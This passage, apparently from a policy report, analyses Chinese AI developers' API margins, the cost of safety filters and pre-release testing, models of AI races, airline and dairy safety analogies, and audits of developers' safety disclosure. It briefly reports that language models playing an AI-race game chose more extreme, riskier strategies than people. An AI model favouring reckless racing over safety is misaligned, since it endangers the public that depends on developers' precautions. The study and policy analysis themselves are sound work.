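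Liang's rule is that API sales should pay back the price of the equipment in ten months. *The Price of Intelligence* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026), a newsletter article adapted from the Chinese outlet LatePost, turns this into a profit margin by assuming that the equipment lasts about five years. For example, a server that costs 600,000 yuan must bring in 60,000 yuan a month to pay for itself in ten months. At that rate, it brings in 3.6 million yuan over five years. If the server is the only cost, the gross profit is 3 million yuan, a margin of 83.3 percent.

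More generally, if a machine pays for itself in *p* months and lasts *n* months, the margin is 1 − *p*/*n*, which depends heavily on *n*. In the transcript, Liang mentions writing servers off over three years or five. With three years, the same rule gives a margin of only 72.2 percent.

The simple calculation leaves out several other things:

- Electricity, networking, storage and maintenance. If these take 10 percent of revenue, the five-year margin falls to 73.3 percent.
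- Falling prices. A server that earns half as much per month after its second year has a lifetime margin of 76.2 percent.
- Idle time. A server with half the expected paid traffic takes twenty months to pay for itself, and the margin drops to 66.7 percent.
- Research, salaries, marketing and the free chatbot, which no API margin includes.

CTB with Zhou Zhou point out that 83.3 percent is close to the leaked 82.9 percent. The match is probably partly luck, because the 0.4-point gap would have to cover electricity and all other expenses, unless Liang was counting the payback after those expenses. DeepSeek also cut the price of its leading model by three-quarters during the seven months, so a single rule can't easily describe the whole period. Still, two very different kinds of evidence indicate a large margin.

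Liang also reportedly said that demand for DeepSeek's tokens hardly responds to price any more, so doubling the price would nearly double revenue and a further cut would attract little extra use. He said DeepSeek kept its prices low anyway because it wanted the model to be affordable and because restraint improved its chances of reaching artificial general intelligence. If he was right about demand, DeepSeek didn't need to charge so little to keep its customers. However, he was speaking to prospective investors, and DeepSeek had not yet made the August price increase that would test his claim.

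### Why rivals earn less at similar prices

In the transcript, Liang says that companies such as Alibaba and Tencent lack DeepSeek's optimizations and probably have costs several times higher. As DeepSeek's founder, he has an interest in saying this, but the arithmetic is plausible. At a margin of 82.9 percent, DeepSeek spends 17.1 yuan for every 100 yuan of API sales. A rival charging the same price would have a margin of 48.7 percent if its costs were three times as high and 14.5 percent if they were five times as high, and it would lose money if they were six times as high.

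*China's AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals* (Li, 2026) reports an estimate by the bank UBS that Chinese providers earn API gross margins of 20 to 40 percent. Zhipu's margin of 24.6 percent falls within that range. A provider that earned such margins at DeepSeek's prices would have costs between three and a half and nearly five times DeepSeek's.

Part of the difference comes from how well a company uses its chips. Li puts utilization at 40 to 50 percent for a typical provider and more than 70 percent for the leading Chinese providers. Going from 45 to 70 percent cuts the chip cost of each token by more than a third. Many Chinese models also reduce computation by activating a tenth or less of their parameters for each task.

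Unlike DeepSeek, most developers measure what a new model costs to run, then decide where it should stand among its competitors on price and performance, according to the newsletter CTB with Zhou Zhou. Their margin is whatever remains. On Moonshot's large Kimi K3 model, that could be very little. The newsletter estimates, from one hardware distributor's test and ordinary rental prices, that a million tokens of input plus a million of output would cost about $17.70 in computing. Moonshot charges $15 for the output, so at that cost it would need to charge at least $2.70 for the input to break even. The newsletter warns that Moonshot's real costs differ, and a large customer would certainly pay less for chips than someone renting one card by the hour.

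The most efficient developer could therefore sustain a low price that hurt some of the competitors that had to match it. The price war probably reduced Zhipu's margins in early 2025, but the accounts don't show that Chinese developers in general were selling tokens at or near cost.

### The cost of protecting every request

Filters and monitoring run on every request, so they directly reduce the gross margin. A filter may check the question, the answer or both, while monitoring may check many requests for signs that a customer is planning an attack.

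Suppose a filter adds 10 percent to running costs. A company with an 82.9 percent gross margin spends 17.1 yuan per 100 yuan of sales, so the filter costs it 1.7 yuan and the margin falls to 81.2 percent. A company with a 10 percent margin spends 90 yuan, so the filter costs it 9 yuan, or nine-tenths of its gross profit.

One way to judge whether 10 percent is realistic is to compare it with Anthropic's figures for its classifiers, which are additional models that screen exchanges for help with weapons. The company reported in 2025 that an early version added 23.7 percent to the computing needed. In January 2026 it put the figure for a redesigned system at about 1 percent. The new system screens every exchange with a check that uses very little computing, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that uses more.

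A Chinese developer might not be able to get the added cost down to 1 percent. A filter of a given size costs the same whichever model it protects, so one that adds 1 percent to the cost of running an expensive model would add 10 percent for a model that costs a tenth as much to run. The table applies all three figures to margins from the accounts and to the 10 percent example.

| Business | Margin without filter | With 1% added cost | With 10% | With 23.7% |
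|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek API, January to July 2026 | 82.9% | 82.7% | 81.2% | 78.8% |
| Zhipu API, January to June 2026 | 24.6% | 23.8% | 17.1% | 6.7% |
| Example with a thin margin | 10.0% | 9.1% | 1.0% | −11.3% |
| Zhipu API, January to June 2025 | −0.4% | −1.4% | −10.4% | −24.2% |

Zhipu's thin margins probably don't explain weak filters there in 2025, because filtering would have cost little compared with research. Its API revenue for that half-year was only 29 million yuan, so a 10 percent filter would have cost about 3 million, or 0.2 percent of what it spent on research. By the first half of 2026, use had grown so much that the same filter would have cost about 62 million yuan, a quarter of Zhipu's gross profit but still only 3 percent of its research budget.

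The filter's cost therefore became harder to dismiss as small just as the margin recovered. A company that runs on investors' money can ignore a few million yuan, but once it has to show shareholders that selling tokens is profitable, seven or eight points of margin matter a great deal, even if it has billions in the bank.

DeepSeek would have paid about 8 million yuan over seven months to filter its API traffic, or about 26 million to filter the free chatbot as well. It could have recovered the API part by raising prices less than 2 percent, and by Liang's account of demand, almost no customers would have left.

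These figures leave out the business a developer loses when a filter blocks harmless questions or slows answers. They also apply only to the developer's own service, not to copies of an open-weight model that other people run.

### The cost of testing before release

Running test questions costs little. A test with 10,000 attempts at dangerous tasks, each using 50,000 tokens (about as many as a typical exchange in 2026), would use 500 million tokens. Even if all of them were output tokens billed at DeepSeek's peak price for V4-Pro, the test would cost $1,980, and DeepSeek's own cost would be perhaps a sixth of that. A hundred times as many attempts would still cost less than $200,000.

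People cost much more, because writing the questions, judging the answers and attacking the safeguards all require specialists. A laboratory trial with volunteers would also cost far more than a question bank.

A team of twenty specialists would cost 40 million yuan (about $5.9 million) a year, at 2 million yuan each including equipment and outside help. This total is an illustrative assumption, and probably a generous one for China.

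| Company | Research budget, 2025 | Team's share of research budget | Team's share of gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | 3,180 million yuan | 1.3% | 13% |
| MiniMax | $252.8 million | 2.3% | 29% |

Whether the team looks expensive depends on what its cost is compared with. It would be a heavy burden on a company that had to pay for it out of gross profit, but neither company funded its research that way. The team would cost 1 or 2 percent of the research budget, an amount managers could move from one project to another. For DeepSeek, the team's annual cost would be less than half a percent of what the company spent on computing infrastructure in seven months.

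Delaying a release could easily cost more than the team. Zhipu's annualized platform revenue grew from $1 billion in early July to $1.6 billion in August, an increase of about $50 million a month in actual sales. If safety testing had postponed all of that growth by one month, Zhipu would have lost roughly $12 million in gross profit at its first-half margin, about twice the team's yearly cost. That is an upper limit, because customers would have kept using the old model and some of the growth had nothing to do with a new release. Even a quarter of that loss on each of several releases a year would exceed the specialists' salaries. A developer could reduce the loss by testing during training if it already employed the specialists.

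## Economic models, laboratory experiments and other industries

A company that can easily afford a safety team can still gain nothing by hiring one. In the simplest economic model, a profit-seeking company adds safety work until the last yuan it spends brings back exactly one yuan, counting both the gross profit on extra sales and the damages and fines avoided.

### When safety pays

Suppose a testing programme costs 10 million yuan and wins 20 million in extra sales. A company with an 83 percent margin, about what DeepSeek reportedly earns on its API, makes 16.6 million in gross profit from those sales and is left with 6.6 million after paying for the programme. A company with a 20 percent margin makes only 4 million and loses 6 million on the programme. The break-even margin is 50 percent. If the programme wins no sales and avoids no liability, both companies lose the full 10 million.

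The table adds three variations. All figures are the company's net gain in millions of yuan.

| Effect of the programme | At an 83% margin | At a 20% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Wins 20 million in sales | +6.6 | −6.0 |
| Wins 20 million in sales and avoids 8 million in expected liability | +14.6 | +2.0 |
| Existing customers pay 20 million more for the same tokens | +10.0 | +10.0 |
| Wins 20 million in sales, but the delay loses 30 million | −18.3 | −12.0 |
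| Wins no sales and avoids no liability | −10.0 | −10.0 |

The margin matters only when safety changes how much a company sells. If customers will pay more for a safer model, the whole increase is profit whatever the margin was, because serving the same tokens costs no more than before. If testing delays a release and loses more sales than it wins, a high margin makes the safety programme look less worthwhile, because each lost sale would have earned more. Higher margins could therefore make a company that is rushing to release a model less willing to wait for testing.

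Liability gives a company less reason to spend on safety when an accident could do more damage than the company can pay for. For example, a company might have a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing an accident that does 5 billion yuan of damage, and a safety programme might halve that chance. If the company would have to pay for all the damage, the programme saves it an average of 2.5 million yuan a year. If the company has only 1 billion yuan to lose before it goes bankrupt, the average saving falls to 500,000 yuan a year, and the victims of an accident would bear the other 4 billion yuan of damage.

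The calculation also assumes that a company can raise money for any profitable project. Zhipu and DeepSeek, which covered their losses with investors' money, come fairly close to meeting this assumption. A company that couldn't raise money might turn down a profitable safety programme because it lacked the cash.

### Tsoy's supply chain

Tsoy gives a fuller version, using the example of competing travel agencies that all buy the same developer's model for their customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives someone bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses its reputation or pays a penalty, and the developer pays nothing.

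First the developer decides how much safety training to give the model. Each agency then negotiates a fee, adds its own safety training and competes for customers. Everyone tries to maximize profit and takes the earlier decisions as given.

An agency's cost of serving a customer is *a* + *b*/*N*^β. *N* is the amount of useful safety data behind its chatbot, *b* is the avoidable cost of accidents when *N* is 1, and *a* is the part of the cost that more data can't reduce. The exponent β sets how quickly accidents become rarer as *N* grows. If β is 1, doubling the data halves the avoidable cost. The agency's own data counts in full toward *N*, but the developer's counts for less because it fits the agency's customers less well.

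From the industry's point of view, the agencies overspend on safety, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from the others, so part of its gain comes at their expense. Tsoy's formulas can be applied to five agencies whose services are close substitutes (0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical), with β equal to 1. Each agency then values a cut in its own costs 3.7 times as highly as the industry does, and ends up with 1.9 times as much safety data as would maximize the industry's profit.

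Tsoy's result that competition raises safety compares what competing agencies do with what they would do if they coordinated. It doesn't imply that adding competitors makes products safer. With the same figures, an agency in the five-agency market has about 20 percent less safety data than one in a two-agency market, because it serves fewer customers and so gains less from making each of them safer.

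The developer has a good reason to invest, because its training makes every agency's chatbot safer at once. But it has to bargain with each agency over the fee and keeps only part of the benefit. Suppose it gets half, the agencies also do some training themselves, and the usefulness of the developer's data grows with the square root of the amount. If the agencies pay a flat subscription, the developer collects about a quarter of the data that would maximize the industry's profit. If they pay by the token, as Chinese API customers usually do, it collects about an eighth, because a higher token price raises an agency's cost of serving each customer and reduces its business, which makes it harder for the developer to get its share.

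Tsoy also considers competition between developers, and the result counts against the thin-margins explanation. A rival developer gives the agencies a cheaper alternative and pushes fees down, but safety investment stays the same because a safety improvement still adds as much as before to what an agency will pay. This holds only if customers find it somewhat difficult to switch. Otherwise developers undercut one another until none of them earns anything and they leave the market. On this reasoning, even with switching as easy as it is in China, a price war would have little effect on safety spending until it threatened a developer's survival.

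Agencies that run an open-weight model generally get less total safety training. In Tsoy's version, they start with the model's basic safety, without the training a paid developer would add.

Tsoy then adds regulation, and assumes that the government enforces it perfectly:

- A minimum standard for the agencies' chatbots changes nothing if they already meet it. A stricter standard makes the agencies train more, and the developer never does less than before.
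- A minimum standard for the developer's model may lead agencies to cut their own training, but the total doesn't fall.
- Larger fines for accidents increase safety training and reduce everyone's profits. Subsidies increase both, at the government's expense.
- Moving existing liability from the agencies to the developer changes only the fee, because the developer charges more to cover it.
- New liability for the developer increases training if most accidents are preventable. Otherwise it can reduce training, because it makes the whole business less profitable.

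Very strict rules can drive the developer out of the market or lead the agencies to give up the technology. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari found that weak regulation reduced safety in an earlier model with one developer and one customer, but Tsoy does not find this effect.

Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. The victims of such risks are mostly outsiders, so *b* is close to zero for these risks unless someone holds the agency responsible. Under the formulas, no one invests in safety when *b* is zero, whatever the price or margin.

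### Models of a race

Tsoy assumes that safety training costs money but never delays a model or makes it less useful. Other researchers treat safety as something that slows development. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) list the resulting race among the factors that worsen every other AI risk.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race without prices or profits. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

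How much a team will risk depends on how much it minds losing, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case has *n* teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Suppose one team lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth *s* times the enmity *e*, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case lowering safety adds ε to the risk of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = μ/(*en*). If μ is at least *en*, every team chooses complete safety.

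The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with μ set to 2, so that capability matters more than risk-taking.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

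*Probability of disaster.*

In this model, more teams and more enmity make a disaster more likely, although extra teams can reduce the risk when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. Knowing rivals' capabilities also increases the danger, because a team that knows a rival is close behind also knows that precautions could lose it the race. A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rivals' has less reason to take risks. Chinese developers can learn a great deal about one another's capabilities by testing one another's open-weight models.

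The numbers have little bearing on the price war because Armstrong and colleagues assume a single race for a decisive prize. Chinese developers release several models a year, and a company that is a month late keeps most of its customers. But the argument doesn't depend on a team's wealth, so it supports the haste explanation.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the causes of racing into impatience, harm that falls on others, and the contest itself. It also describes two other models from 2026. In one, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues show that splitting an industry among more companies shifts its resources toward speed. In the other, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms facing a shared danger and find that the firms can race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. They also find that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to maintain, which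 seems to contradict the result about information. Both results can hold if secrecy leads companies that would race anyway to race less intensely, but makes it harder for companies that have agreed to slow down to check on each other.

### An experiment with 338 people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that finds research participants. Of these, 340 finished and 338 entered the main analysis, which covered 2,888 decisions by 172 pairs.

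Each participant played a company racing against one other company, and in every round chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved the company one step forward and Unsafe moved it one and a half. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit of play money, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so its expected length was nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

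A winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose everything earned in the game. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a 60 percent maximum, for example, a winner who chose Unsafe in three of nine rounds had a 20 percent chance of losing everything. Players who lost the race did not face this risk.

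Some simple arithmetic shows how strong the incentives were. The table gives a player's average earnings in a nine-round game.

| Player's choices | Rival's choices | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unsafe once | Always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |

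When the risk was high, two careful players did much better than two reckless ones. But a single Unsafe round against a careful rival was enough to win the whole prize, and a player who stayed Safe against a reckless rival earned almost nothing.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses before the experiment, and the data did not support them. They expected people to be more careful with a 90 percent maximum than with a 60 percent maximum, but the shares of Unsafe choices from the second round on were 56.4 and 55.8 percent. Participants' appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, did not predict their choices either. In the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, the share was 64.0 percent, a modest difference that was barely statistically significant.

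The more interesting findings came from unplanned analyses. A player whose rival had just chosen Unsafe had more than twice the odds of choosing Unsafe next. People who started with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later. Copying a reckless rival makes sense given the payoffs, so fear or anger isn't needed to explain it. But the size of the rival's effect is uncertain. In a statistical model that accounts for each pair's general level of risk-taking, the estimated effect on players who had just chosen Safe is less than half as large and narrowly misses statistical significance.

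The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. In the simplest analysis that includes race position, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, if anything. Falling behind went with more Unsafe choices mainly when both players had just chosen Safe, and this result was statistically significant in only one of the two versions of the full analysis. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that falling behind went with fewer Unsafe choices.

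The experiment can't show that competition makes companies less safe, because every participant had a rival and the rules of competition never changed. Testing that would require a group playing alone, or groups with different prizes for winning. The game also left out prices, customers and profit margins. Players saw each other's safety choices after every round, whereas a Chinese developer can see a rival's new model but usually not the tests behind it, so companies that copy each other's caution or recklessness often have to guess how careful their rivals were.

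The game probably understated the incentive to take risks, because the winner bore the whole loss from a setback, while a real developer could leave much of the harm to other people. But a company also has lawyers, a reputation, employees who may object, and far more than £2 at stake, all of which may make it more cautious. Replacing the participants with AI doesn't remove these differences. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that language models playing the same game followed more extreme strategies than people did.

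### Profits and accidents at American airlines

Airlines provide better evidence on whether less profitable companies are less safe, because serious accidents are hard to hide and the records go back decades. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) studied 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. It compared each airline's accident rate with its operating margin (profit before interest and taxes as a share of revenue) in the previous year. The comparison adjusted for the length of flights, experience, foreign routes, Alaskan conditions and changes over time.

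An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation in the sample) was associated with 7.4 percent fewer accidents. At the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that is a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The estimate is rather imprecise, but it became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years. This makes it unlikely that the association exists only because well-run airlines tend to be both safe and profitable.

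The link was strongest for the smaller airlines in the sample, and Rose found no clear effect among the largest. One possible reason is that large airlines can borrow more easily and so don't have to cut maintenance in a bad year. Another is that the Federal Aviation Administration, which sets and enforces safety rules, watches the large airlines more closely.

The price war among US airlines is a more direct comparison. The US government stopped controlling fares and routes in 1978, and new airlines entered the market. Rose (1987), in *Financial Influences on Airline Safety*, found no decline in safety afterwards, and neither did the 1990 study. Safety rules stayed in force throughout, so airlines could compete on fares but still had to maintain their planes.

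Later research complicates the link between profit and safety. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* reports an analysis by Madsen of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines were safest when their profits were far above or far below those of the recent past. An accident became 7 percent less likely for every 10 percent by which an airline missed or exceeded its profit goal. Madsen suggests that managers who are close to a target may economize on safety without consciously deciding to. If the same happens at AI companies, the dangerous time may be when a small saving would let a company reach its profit target.

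Rose's percentages don't transfer to Chinese AI companies. Airlines don't normally have losses anywhere near as heavy as Zhipu's. Maintenance and training are a large part of an airline's costs, while safety testers would be a small part of an AI developer's. A crash also kills the airline's own passengers and destroys its aircraft, which gives customers and insurers strong reasons to demand safety. The different results for small and large airlines are more useful, because they suggest that money matters most where a company has trouble raising it and the regulator leaves it room to economize.

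### The 2008 milk scandal

China's best-known case of price pressure and unsafe products came from the dairy industry. On 8 September 2008, a local newspaper in Gansu reported that 14 babies had kidney stones after drinking the same infant formula. Three days later, officials identified the manufacturer as Sanlu, a dairy company in Hebei. Its milk powder contained melamine, a chemical used to make plastics.

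Suppliers had watered down raw milk and added melamine, a cheap way to hide the missing protein. The Dairy Site's *Chinese Milk Boom and the Melamine Scandal* explains that melamine let diluted milk pass the standard protein test, and that milk dealers preferred it to other additives because it had no taste or smell.

The sources disagree about whether milk prices were held down or rising. The Dairy Site describes rising feed costs, with milk prices held down by government controls and cutthroat competition, and reports that Sanlu paid farms less than 7 cents a pint. The US-China Business Council's *Ethical Supply Chain Management* also blames higher feed costs and the food price controls that took effect in 2007. But Gale and Hu's *Supply Chain Issues in China's Milk Adulteration Incident* (2009) describes milk prices climbing sharply in 2007 as companies competed for raw milk.

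Either low margins or high milk prices could have encouraged cheating. A farmer whose feed costs more than the milk brings in may dilute the milk to stay in business, but diluting it also earns more when milk is expensive. The scandal is therefore better evidence for a general link between financial pressure and unsafe products than for the idea that low prices alone cause them.

Margins did affect safety elsewhere in the food industry. A July 2009 US Department of Agriculture report, quoted in Food Quality & Safety, found that some Chinese producers and merchants added toxic substances or skimped on safety controls to improve "razor-thin profit margins". Weak supervision made this easier. The US-China Business Council notes that almost anyone could run a milk collection station without training or a background check. China's quality inspection agency did not revoke an exemption from inspection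 until about a week after the scandal became public.

The industry's structure also contributed. Large dairy companies bought from scattered small farms through collection stations. *Quality control in food supply chain management* (Chen, Zhang and Delaurentis, 2013) shows how such a decentralized supply chain can distort quality. As with Tsoy's developer and its customers, the people who could most easily have made the product safe received only part of the benefit.

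The comparison with language models is loose, because milk dealers deliberately added something harmful, while an AI company that skips a test may believe its model is safe. The dealers also knew enough chemistry to beat the milk test, so ignorance was not their main problem.

Customers also punished the dairy industry in a way that AI customers may not punish AI developers. Sixth Tone reports that many foreign brands entered the market as parents lost trust in domestic milk, and that regulators quickly introduced new oversight. The share of dairy farms with more than 100 cows rose from under 20 percent to 53 percent in nine years. These changes came after doctors had connected sick babies to one product. Investigators would find it harder to connect a cyberattack or a weapon to one language model, especially if the attacker had downloaded a copy and run it privately. Without that connection,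 the developer would lose few sales and pay no damages, so even a serious accident might do little to make safety profitable.

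## Audits of what developers disclose about safety

The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 model releases by nine Chinese developers in *Beijing Will Not Pace the Frontier*, an October 2026 report. It found published safety test results for 31 releases, or 3.6 percent. Only nine releases, about 1 percent, had a result by launch.

### What the SemiAnalysis count measures

For each release, SemiAnalysis in effect checked whether the developer had published a safety test result at launch and whether it had published one at any time since. The launch figure matters more for open-weight models, because a developer that publishes a bad result later can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

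A "yes" in these audits is weak evidence of a test's quality. Developers have no common standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, so one company may publish a single benchmark score and another a long report.

The four large companies in the sample published results for 2 percent of their releases, and the five start-ups for 6.3 percent. The thin-margins explanation predicts the opposite, since the large companies have other businesses to pay for safety work. But the start-ups' lead is smaller when companies are compared instead of releases. The table's figures are approximate because they were calculated from the percentages and totals.

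| | Four large companies | Five start-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Releases | 540 | 320 |
| Releases with a safety result | 11 | 20 |
| Releases per company | 135 | 64 |
| Results per company | 2.8 | 4 |

The start-ups disclosed safety results three times as often per release as the large companies, but published only about one and a half times as many results per company. The two ratios differ because each large company released twice as many models as each start-up.

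The total of 135 must include many variants, because no company trains that many separate models from scratch in a couple of years. Developers often release a model in several sizes, with versions for chat or coding and compressed copies that run on cheaper machines. If a large company releases one model in six sizes, each as a base version, a chat version and a compressed copy, that makes eighteen releases. If it tests only the largest chat version and publishes the result, its disclosure rate is 5.6 percent, while a start-up that releases a single version and publishes the same test scores 100 percent. The distortion can also go the other way, because one report covering the whole family adds eighteen to the company's total if every version counts as a yes.

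Variants sometimes need their own tests. A version trained further on code, for example, may be better at cyberattacks than the chat model it came from. But a developer that has tested whether its largest model can help with weapons learns little by repeating the test on a version a hundredth of the size.

The overall rate is low even after a generous correction for variants. If only one release in ten was a new model rather than a variant, and every published result was about a new model, developers would have published results for 36 percent of their new models, and for about 10 percent by launch. The difference between large companies and start-ups is much less certain, because the five start-ups published only about twenty results, and one unusually open company could account for most of them.

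### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers fewer companies in far more detail. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, chose nine developers, mainly by how their models ranked on a public leaderboard in April 2026. Its staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six domains from company documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. They also sent each company a survey, which five answered. Zhipu, which trades as Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to respond.

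Seven experts then graded the companies from A to F. They included Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Each expert graded the domains closest to their own field, against an absolute standard, and decided how much weight to give each indicator. A company's grade in each domain was the average of the experts' grades, and its overall grade was the average of its six domain grades, on the American scale from 4 points for an A to 0 for an F.

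| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− | B− | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | B− |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D− | C− | D+ |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 0.88 | F | C− | D− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C− | D− | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D− | F | D | D |
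| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D− | F | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | D− |

*The overall score also includes existential safety, where no company did better than a D+, and governance.*

Zhipu and Alibaba are effectively tied. If one expert changed one domain grade by a single step, such as from D to D+, a company's overall score would move by about 0.01. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the experts disagreed.

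All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of biological, chemical or cyber risk testing for DeepSeek's V4 or Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max. Zhipu stated in its survey that it had released the same version of its model that went through its final safety evaluations, so it apparently did evaluate the model, but it published no details.

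Zhipu's technical report for GLM-5 does include one potentially relevant number, a score of 43.2 percent on CyberGym, a benchmark that measures whether an AI can find vulnerabilities in real software. Zhipu presented the score as a sign of the model's skill and didn't say what score would have called for stronger safeguards. Anthropic ran CyberGym on Claude Opus 4.7 and reported the result as part of an assessment of cyber risk. Zhipu evidently could run at least this test and was willing to publish the result when it helped to sell the model.

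The survey also gives a rare look at a Chinese safety team. Zhipu reported a "Safety Center" with at least ten technical staff, who work on immediate product safety, such as filters and defenses against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering forbidden questions). It had commissioned no independent tests of its model before release, but it claimed that it had a formal emergency plan, had held a live drill within the past year, and could return every user to an earlier model within twelve hours. The institute took such answers on trust because it has no way to check them.

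### The bias toward publication

The index may favor Western habits of publication, because its graders rely mainly on public documents and a Chinese company may do its safety paperwork for officials instead. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes a registration process that requires a safety assessment report of more than 100 pages, which could earn a company little credit in the index. However, the requirements ChinaTalk lists are mostly about training data and content controls, so the reports probably wouldn't fill the gap on weapons or loss of control.

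Some indicators favor Western companies almost by design. One is whether a company has reported its practices to the G7, though no Chinese company is based in a G7 country. Another concerns the European Union's code of practice for AI. Two more reward cooperation with the Future of Life Institute itself, by answering its survey and endorsing an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence. Zhipu answered the survey, and its chief executive, Peng Zhang, was the only leader of the nine companies to sign the statement.

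To correct for the difference between countries, the institute gave the experts a summary of the relevant Chinese rules for each domain. According to the index, the ratings of Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own safety leadership. The scores may therefore credit the companies with work the law required, and they may also miss work the companies did in private. National rules apply to all three companies, so they don't explain why Zhipu scored higher than DeepSeek.

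The current-harms domain partly tests the objection, because it relies more on benchmark results and reported incidents than on what companies write about themselves. In that domain, Zhipu and Alibaba scored only one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and well above Meta. In risk assessment, they scored more than two full grades below the leaders. Much of the Chinese companies' deficit therefore comes from areas where the scores depend on evidence that only the companies can supply.

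The comparison is imperfect because lawsuits over suicides and self-harm lowered some of the American grades. The benchmarks also cover much ordinary product safety, including refusals that a company would train into a model for other reasons. A company could score well on them without checking whether its model helps someone grow a pathogen.

There is thin evidence that DeepSeek tests its models privately. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a claim from at least one anonymous source that DeepSeek tests for dangerous capabilities before each release but doesn't disclose it. The post puts the chance that DeepSeek runs state-of-the-art tests at less than one in five, though it may run cruder ones. Private tests would not necessarily have made the models safer. According to an article in Just Security, a US government testing center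 has found Chinese models' safeguards consistently weak, so if DeepSeek does test, it either missed the problems or released the models anyway.

### Margins and grades compared

If thin margins were the main obstacle to safety work, DeepSeek and Alibaba should both score higher than Zhipu, and Alibaba possibly higher than DeepSeek. The table lists the index scores alongside margins from company accounts, leaks and forecasts.

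| Company | Gross margin in 2026 | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 63% overall (forecast) | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 39% overall (first quarter) | 2.28 |
| Zhipu | 24.6% on API sales, 26.4% overall (first half) | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No figure for token sales, but a rich parent | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek | 82.9% on API sales, 44.6% overall (to July) | 0.47 |

DeepSeek has by far the highest API margin of the Chinese companies and the lowest score. Alibaba is wealthy but scored no higher than Zhipu, which lost money. OpenAI's overall margin is lower than DeepSeek's, but its score is almost five times as high.

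A defender of the thin-margins explanation could answer that a company's capacity to pay testers depends on the amount of its gross profit, not on its margin. DeepSeek's overall gross profit was about 212 million yuan in seven months, or 30 million a month. Zhipu's was about 252 million in six months, or 42 million a month. By this measure Zhipu had more to spend, and the two companies' scores are in the order the explanation predicts. DeepSeek also raised its 50 billion yuan in June, too late to affect the index, which covers evidence only up to 3 June.

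This defense rescues the explanation only for the two start-ups, because Alibaba had much more money than either.

Changes over time don't support the explanation either. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 indexes, Zhipu's grade fell from D to D− while its API margin rose slightly, and DeepSeek's grade fell from D to F. But the Future of Life Institute had added two indicators and a new expert, and a safety team hired in the spring might not have produced anything by June.

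The larger problem is that the index includes only three Chinese developers, and API margins are known for only two of them. If margins had no effect, the developer with the higher margin would still score lower half the time. Even a perfect match between margin and grade across all three would be weak evidence, because three companies can be ranked in only six ways, so chance alone would produce a match one time in six.

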